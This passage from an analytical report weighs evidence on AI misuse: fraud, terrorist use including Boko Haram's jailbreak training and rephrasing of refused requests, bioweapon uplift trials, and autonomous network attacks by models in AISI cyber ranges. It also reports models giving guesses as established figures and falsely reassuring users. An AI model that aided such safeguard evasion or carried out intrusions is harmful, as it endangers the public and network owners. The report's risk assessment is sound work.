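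Criminals can also use AI routinely without discussing it much. A fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot to translate a letter, for example, has no need to ask a forum for help. On Dread, posts about AI in the tools stage attracted no more attention than other posts, which *All the Pieces Matter!* takes as a sign that members had come to treat AI as normal.

AI has so far probably made existing criminal businesses bigger and cheaper to run, and created few new ones. Europol still described autonomous agents as "a developing driver" of fraud in 2026, although it expects them to raise the threat to unprecedented levels. The 17-organisation campaign is evidence of what an agent can do for a capable criminal, but not of how many criminals use agents this way.

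Losses don't necessarily rise in proportion to activity, either. Romance scammers on the forums complained that potential victims had grown suspicious of automated messages or were already talking to chatbots of their own. Some went back to writing to fewer people by hand and charging more.

### Many moderate harms

Even so, small improvements across a large industry add up. If AI raised the losses reported to the FBI by 5%, the increase would be about $1 billion a year, spread over so many victims that no single case would stand out. According to ASIS, Europol says the criminal network Black Axe makes billions of euros a year through "many small-scale operations".

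Laws written for single catastrophes cover almost none of this crime. California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion in one incident, more than the combined losses from all 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI. If each of the 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, under 1% of the threshold.

Money is also a poor measure of the harm in some of the worst cases. The FBI's AI-related complaints included 214 about crimes against children, with recorded losses of under $10,000, and 763 about harassment or stalking. On one forum, an advertiser offered to turn a picture of any woman into a fake nude for $1.

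The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Chinese and international experts, recommends testing models before release where the damage could be widespread and irreversible, and quick detection and containment where harm is frequent and spreads fast. For fraud and extortion, that would mean closing accounts promptly and warning other companies, which the laws aimed at catastrophes do little to require.

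## What have terrorist groups and lone attackers done with them?

Most of the evidence about how terrorists use AI comes from outside the AI companies. Governments pool intelligence, police search attackers' phones and computers, and one researcher has interviewed former fighters. This evidence gives a broad picture of what members of terrorist groups do with AI, but it rarely includes their conversations with it. Police sometimes recover a lone attacker's conversations, but usually only after an attack.

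### Propaganda and recruitment

Extremists use AI most visibly to make propaganda. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes supporters using AI generators to make fake videos, memes and audio. Much of this material is hateful but legal, because most AI tools are trained to refuse illegal content. Some users get around the refusals with jailbreaks and share their methods. Extremists also use chatbots to spread propaganda and attract recruits.

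AI can also translate propaganda. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with extremist material, described an Islamic State supporter who claimed to have used AI to transcribe and translate the group's messages.

Better propaganda could lead to more attacks. In its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) writes that military pressure has made it harder for al-Qaeda and Islamic State to organise complex attacks abroad, so they now put more effort into inspiring people who already live in the West. The man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used tactics that Islamic State had promoted. But nobody has shown that AI-made propaganda persuades more people to attack than older propaganda does.

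### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence of AI use in combat comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is now Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

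Before attacks, the factions used these models to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. One former member said this made the explosions bigger. Commanders also asked for tactical advice during operations and reviewed failures with a model afterwards. One fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60. He said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

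Some of the advice was bad or badly used. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP tried to copy motorcycle jumps from a film to get its fighters over defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump.

Both factions set up specialist units to run the accounts and pay for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the models themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back an answer. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had brought laptops and trained ISWAP's leaders in person to write prompts and jailbreaks. One session drew 30 to 50 people. Members of the rival faction said they had learned from other jihadist contacts.

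The models refused some requests, but trained members then rephrased them, asked the foreign trainers for help or moved to another account. Safeguards are less likely to stop such a group than a single user who gives up after a refusal, because the trainers can pass one person's successful method on to everyone they teach.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and she doesn't claim that it made any attack possible. Former members may misremember, exaggerate or credit a model with something that experienced bomb-makers worked out. Accounts of her study also give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. According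 to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they were describing much weaker models than today's and safeguards that developers have since changed.

ISWAP has certainly become more active, but that doesn't show how much AI contributed. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) counts more than 500 ISWAP attacks between January and October 2025. Seven of them used drones, compared with one in 2024. The monitors attribute the group's growing prominence to the weakening of other Islamic State branches, and describe reinforced bases and specialised training for its fighters. Any of these could have made its attacks more effective.

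### Official assessments

Governments and international bodies differ on how far this has spread. The UN monitors, who considered information up to mid-December 2025, thought terrorist groups had become better at using AI, mainly for propaganda, but did not consider this "a step change in capability".

According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), the UN secretary-general's July 2026 report went further, calling AI a recurring feature of terrorist activity and saying investigators had found terrorists using it to choose targets, detect surveillance and evade the police. Europol also reports that extremists used AI for preliminary research before attacks, but does not say in how many cases.

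The American assessment, published in March, doesn't mention terrorists' use of AI in its sections on terrorism, AI or weapons of mass destruction. American agencies judged that lone attackers based in the United States were the most likely source of a terrorist attack there. This doesn't contradict the UN reports, because the agencies were choosing the most serious threats to the United States over the next year, and Boko Haram fights mainly around Lake Chad.

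The change in the UN's reports could reflect better information as much as a change in behaviour. Juelich's interviewees described training sessions from 2023 onwards, but more than two years later the monitors still considered AI mainly a propaganda tool. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying on commercial and open-source products. The Boko Haram accounts fit that forecast fairly well, because the factions bought ordinary subscriptions and used them for dozens of small problems.

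### Attackers acting alone

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that lone actors have used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. It cites a January 2025 CNN report about a single explosion in Las Vegas and a 2026 BBC report about a Florida lawsuit accusing OpenAI of letting ChatGPT aid mass shooters. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially for bombings, but there are other cases.

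On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks, and the sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. ChatGPT probably saved him some time but made little difference to the result, because a Special Forces soldier could have found the same information with a search engine.

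AI's role in the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is harder to judge. The explosion killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. The FBI said records from an AI chat program, which it did not name, showed him researching how to make powerful explosions. The answers might have improved the bomb's design, but the FBI did not establish how useful they were. Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with sending him large quantities of explosive material, and said the two had experimented together at Bartkus's home a few months earlier.

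In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to chat records in the case, the student charged with the shooting had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources. A student would have known roughly when the building was busy, and police said he used a relative's gun. It is more troubling that his questions, read together, suggested what he might do.

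Europol attributes 12 of the 22 terrorist attacks carried out in the EU in 2025 to people acting alone, nine of whom used a blade. These attackers didn't need much expertise, and an AI model can add very little to someone's ability to use a knife. It could make more difference to bombing, where mistakes are common and instructions found online may be wrong.

A model may also help an attacker avoid being caught, which GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes from technical help. A plotter who can ask a model no longer needs to contact other extremists, some of whom may be informants or under surveillance. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure, and Europol reports that their internet searches led to their detection. If they had asked a model running on their own computer, they might not have made those searches. The published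 cases can't show how often attackers avoid detection this way, because police know about chatbot use mainly where an attacker left records.

### When should a company warn the police?

A chatbot company may be the only outsider to see a plan before an attack. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an account whose user had described gun violence. OpenAI closed the account, and its staff discussed contacting the Canadian police but decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

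OpenAI gave the police information about the account after the shooting and also found that the user had opened a second one. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, so a better refusal might not have made a difference. Reporting the user to the police eight months before the shooting might have made one, but the police already knew the shooter from earlier visits to the family's home, and the report might not have led to an arrest.

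OpenAI said in August 2025 that its human reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After Tumbler Ridge, it loosened its criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

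American law generally lets companies decide whether to report a customer's threat of violence. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but no general federal rule requires the same for threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act lets them give the authorities the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its narrow definition of such incidents doesn't cover a customer's plan to shoot people at a school.

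Families of victims have sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. The closest established duty comes from *Tarasoff*, in which a patient killed a woman after talking about it in therapy. California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company has a weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with a patient, and it may not know their real names. But it can search every conversation automatically, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's staff had already read the messages.

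The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear when a chatbot counts as a hosting service, because lawmakers wrote the rule for companies that store what users post.

A broad duty would produce many false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 50 of whom are preparing an attack. A filter that catches 90% of those 50 and flags only one in 10,000 of the others would flag 45 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Reviewers could clear many of the innocent people, such as novelists and people venting anger, but the police would still visit some of them. People who fear such a visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, or move to a model that nobody monitors.

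A referral is more useful against a lone attacker in a country with functioning police than against an organisation like Boko Haram, whose foreign contacts helped manage its accounts. In Boko Haram's case, it might be most useful for the company to warn other developers, since the factions used several models at once.

### Has any terrorist used AI to get a weapon of mass destruction?

No terrorist is publicly known to have used AI to obtain a CBRN weapon. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members told her the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Conventional weapons can also kill many people, and if the interviewees are right, AI has already made some of the group's bombs more powerful.

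The absence of a case makes it unlikely that past models let large numbers of unskilled people make these weapons. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. If AI had enabled an average of one attack with them a year since then, and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be only about 2%.

Four years without an attack is much weaker evidence about rare attacks. If attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in four years. Righetti's estimates of the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic are lower still, at about 0.15% a year without advanced AI and 1% with it. Four years without such an epidemic would be 99.4% likely on the first estimate and 96% likely on the second, so the record can't distinguish between them. The most capable models have also existed for only part of that time, and a group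 that started working with one this year might need several more years to finish. Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack came about five years after the group first tried to make a chemical or biological weapon.

The absence also doesn't show which obstacle has stopped terrorists so far. Few groups may have tried, models may have refused to help, or groups may have got good advice and failed for other reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to building such a weapon, and that groups which depend on local people for recruits and money have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. Better models may change little if the main obstacle is materials or organisation, but if it is expertise, the past four years are a poor basis for predicting the next four.

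Governments may also know of attempts they haven't made public. An intelligence service that caught a group asking a model about pathogens would have good reason to keep quiet, to protect its sources and avoid publicizing the method. A developer might close the group's account without telling anyone. So the public record is better evidence that no such attack has succeeded than that nobody has tried.

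## How much closer does a model bring a small group to a biological or chemical weapon?

Researchers have no known attack to study, so they have run experiments. A group that wants a biological or chemical weapon must plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it. Most of the experiments deal with planning. One large trial tested beginners in a laboratory on some of the skills needed for production. None of the trials described here covered release or required participants to obtain dangerous materials.

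Planning a weapon depends largely on written knowledge, but producing one also takes hands-on skill, which Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked. A beginner has to keep samples free of contamination, tell by eye whether cells are healthy and work out why something failed. A chatbot can describe how to do these tasks and comment on a photograph, but it can't watch the user do them.

### Three kinds of test

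The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used automated test, asks models about practical problems in virology and gives credit only for picking out every correct statement in a list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its model with looser safeguards for vetted users, reports a score of 58%, against an average of 22% for human experts. Tests like this measure how well a model answers questions, but not whether someone without training could ask the right question or recognise the right answer.

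In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a dangerous scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. They notice subtle errors that an automated test would miss. But the panels are small, and specialists already know what to ask, so their ratings are a poor measure of how much the model would help a beginner.

Human uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model, give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

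### A large gain on paper

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. The researchers came from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. The novices worked entirely on screen and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Ten of the novices had studied subjects such as English or philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without. Participants with AI access could consult several models and compare the answers. These included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus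 4.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The odds ratio's 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. However, only ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, participants knew which condition they were in, and some had experience writing prompts.

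On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts. The experts were at some disadvantage, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. Novices with AI also got most of the answers wrong.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25% and experts 33%. The novices were evidently failing to get the best answers out of the models, or failing to trust them. Someone with more practice using the models might do considerably better.

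The models made no measurable difference on one long virology task, where novices with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers had given both groups the key published paper, and they suspect that this left participants only to read the information rather than search for it. If so, part of the gain on other tasks came from help finding the right source, and a trained biologist who knew the literature would gain less. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

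### A small and uncertain gain in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of what novices can do in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

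The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no technical help. The participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

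The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The result is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the upper end, AI would have raised the share of people who succeeded from 6.6% to about 17%. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had supposed that future AI might bring an increase about this large when he estimated the risk of an epidemic. The trial neither supports nor rules out his assumption.

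The other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help.

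Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how many people in each group would succeed and how much AI would help. That is a reason for caution about Righetti's estimates of epidemic risk, which similar experts and forecasters reviewed.

### Why the two results diverge

Specialists write most test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to spot a wrong answer or think of the next question.

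Much of the advice was wrong. The models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about which DNA and chemicals to use in the assembly task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show correct technique. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

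More than half of the trial's internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners to learn without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and the models' mistakes in that task were about information rather than technique. Better models could correct these mistakes, but they would still have trouble teaching manual skills.

The on-screen study shows that a model can help an untrained person plan and look things up, which matters for a lone attacker at the start of a project. The laboratory trial is more relevant to whether that person could go on to make anything. Neither is a good test of how much a model would help a trained group that lacks one speciality.

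### What trained people gain

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found in its own trials that Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. They add that earlier uplift studies used extremely small groups, sometimes of eight to ten people.

More recent exercises focus on people with doctorates. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group formed five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, a defensive problem that requires some of the same planning as an attack.

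The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still noticed things the model had missed, such as a conflict between several of the proposed genetic changes. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

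That conclusion is tentative because every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without it, but nobody tested that. Good general microbiologists might have come close to the specialists without the model.

Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, with 16 people working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare-earth elements. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' 16 hours of work without the model would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

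Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 produced similar results. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model made tenfold errors in scale, presented guesses as established figures and reassured users about real obstacles. It revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them into the next step.

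Anthropic also asked staff with scientific training to try to design a new agent using the model. The plans were only marginally feasible, and the staff had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers. This result and the laboratory trial suggest that people with some training gain more than complete beginners, at least in planning. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme was run by a virologist who needed to grow bacteria, and a model might now supply the kind of written knowledge that such a person lacks.

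Skilled users are already a concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work could help develop biological weapons.

### What the newest system cards conclude

Developers publish a system card for each major model, describing the model's abilities and the tests they ran. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

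A model crosses the CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. It crosses the CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

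| Claude model | Date | People with basic training | Well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | Anthropic could not rule out help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossing CB-1 | Below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Limited help | – |
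| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossing CB-1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as crossing CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | – | Below CB-2 |

AI companies' judgments that their models might help people with basic training are precautionary. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help such people, although it had not seen them succeed. OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help. These decisions are consistent with a laboratory trial that found little benefit. A company that waited for a trial to prove the danger before adding protections would have released the model without them long before the results came in.

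According to Zhang's study of attacker profiles, Anthropic acknowledged when it released Opus 4.6 that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that the model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that it might soon be impossible to determine clearly whether a model had reached the next threshold. The same month, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

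By June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For Opus 4.6, it had said only that it could not rule out such help. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, because a model can save a team a lot of work without replacing its most important expert.

Later models have changed this assessment only a little. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1, but also weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no improvement on several of these weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of CB-2, but doubts that these methods would give advance warning of a model that crosses that threshold.

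Neither threshold mentions states. CB-2 is the more relevant of the two to a moderately resourced state programme, which may have laboratories and trained staff but lack a particular specialist. It is less relevant to a major power, which already employs such specialists and would mainly gain speed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes since the previous report, so assessments from early and late 2026 may not use exactly the same standard.

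### How strong is the sceptical case?

Sceptics can point out that the laboratory trial removed several obstacles an attacker would face. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project. Even the nine people who finished the core tasks did not show they could set up a laboratory, let alone make a dangerous virus in secret.

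These obstacles are a good reason to think that most groups have a low chance of success, but a weaker reason to think that models don't matter, because groups without AI face them too. The obstacles are also smaller for an attacker who already works in a university laboratory, such as the radicalised researcher in Zhang's example.

The sceptics' argument that skill is the main obstacle has better support. People with only the internet did about as well as people with the leading models, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. If information were the main obstacle, heavier use should have helped. Much of the information is public, and the virology task in which both groups had the key paper suggests that a model adds less once someone has found the right source.

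But Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is evidence against claims that AI had made virus production easy for beginners by mid-2025, but it doesn't prove that AI made no difference.

The trial's short length is another limitation. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. With more time, the AI group's lead at intermediate steps might have led to more completed projects. The internet group might equally have caught up, since an attacker with years to spare needs a tool that mainly saves time less.

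The models have also improved. In the on-screen study, novices using 2025 models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, half of what Mythos 5.1 now scores alone. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer biology systems make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA. It is unclear how much this improvement would help a beginner in the laboratory, because the 2025 models also did much better on tests than their users did in the laboratory.

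The most important reply is that both trials tested people working alone, while a small group needs only one member to succeed at each task. If ten beginners each had the internet group's 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 50%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.3, as Hong and colleagues estimate for those tasks, the group's chance would be about 60%. These figures apply only to simplified tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, and real recruits might all make the same mistake. Still, they show that a result of "only 5%" is less reassuring for a group than for an individual.

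On balance, the evidence suggests that models have made planning considerably easier and laboratory work somewhat easier for beginners. The effect on groups with some training is the most uncertain, because they can use a model's advice better than beginners can and neither uplift trial tested them. A laboratory trial of people with some training, using current models, would be more informative than another set of exam questions.

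### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence about chemical weapons. Neither of the two large trials covered them, and all of Anthropic's automated tests of weapons-related ability for Mythos 5.1 were about biology. Anthropic therefore based its verdict on chemistry largely on red-teaming, in which three chemistry experts rated the model. Two considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. The third gave it zero, the score for a model that adds nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

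Three ratings are too few to explain why the experts disagreed. The third expert may have asked harder questions, marked more strictly or found a real weakness in the model. Because CB-1 covers both chemical and biological weapons, readers also can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same verdict on chemical weapons alone.

The results from biology may not apply to chemical weapons. If Danzig is right that trained chemists can follow a recipe, a model would add little to a group that already has a good chemist, and could add more to one that doesn't. Either group would still have to obtain ingredients that governments control and handle them without poisoning itself.

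Chemical agents also don't spread from person to person. The number of victims depends on how much of the agent a group makes and how well the group releases it, so help with planning alone would be less useful than it might be with a contagious virus. A few competent amateurs would be less likely to cause a catastrophe with a chemical weapon, but they could still kill people, as Aum did without AI.

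## How much does a model add to an attacker's power over computer networks?

An intruder does almost all the work of breaking into a computer network with software, so a model that can operate software can both advise on an attack and carry one out. Researchers can test this directly by having a model attack a replica network that nobody depends on and seeing how far it gets.

### What an intruder has to do

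An attacker begins by finding out which of the target's computers can be reached from the internet. One of them may run a program with a known flaw, or accept a password stolen from an employee. That first computer rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker searches it for more passwords, gains administrator privileges and moves deeper into the network. The attacker needs this access to steal files, lock them or interfere with machinery.

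An intruder who fails at one stage can often try another route within minutes, so persistence matters a great deal. An AI agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a competitor exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is closer to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges that simulate whole networks, with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. The model gets a starting point and a goal, then works alone. Testers count the steps it completes. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

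### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. No public model had yet completed the whole attack. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a full attempt at about £65.

A month later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower,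 a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way through that the range's builders didn't know about.

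OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Range | Complete successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
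| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

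### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore show what an attacker could do with a copy that lacks those safeguards. An ordinary OpenAI customer would get much less help.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to throw them out. It also reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Gangs can buy this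 kind of foothold from other criminals, so the error matters less when judging the threat they pose.

Other conditions made the task harder. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in and nobody to trick. The Russian and Chinese hackers in Anthropic's reports relied heavily on deceiving people and stealing their passwords.

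GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all twelve runs, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below about 78%. But because every run used the same network, the results are much weaker evidence about how many other networks it could take over.

Models' ability seems more uneven in tests on real products. The security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

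Both kinds of test are relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating on the second ground. Irregular's results for the older Astra model leave more doubt about the first.

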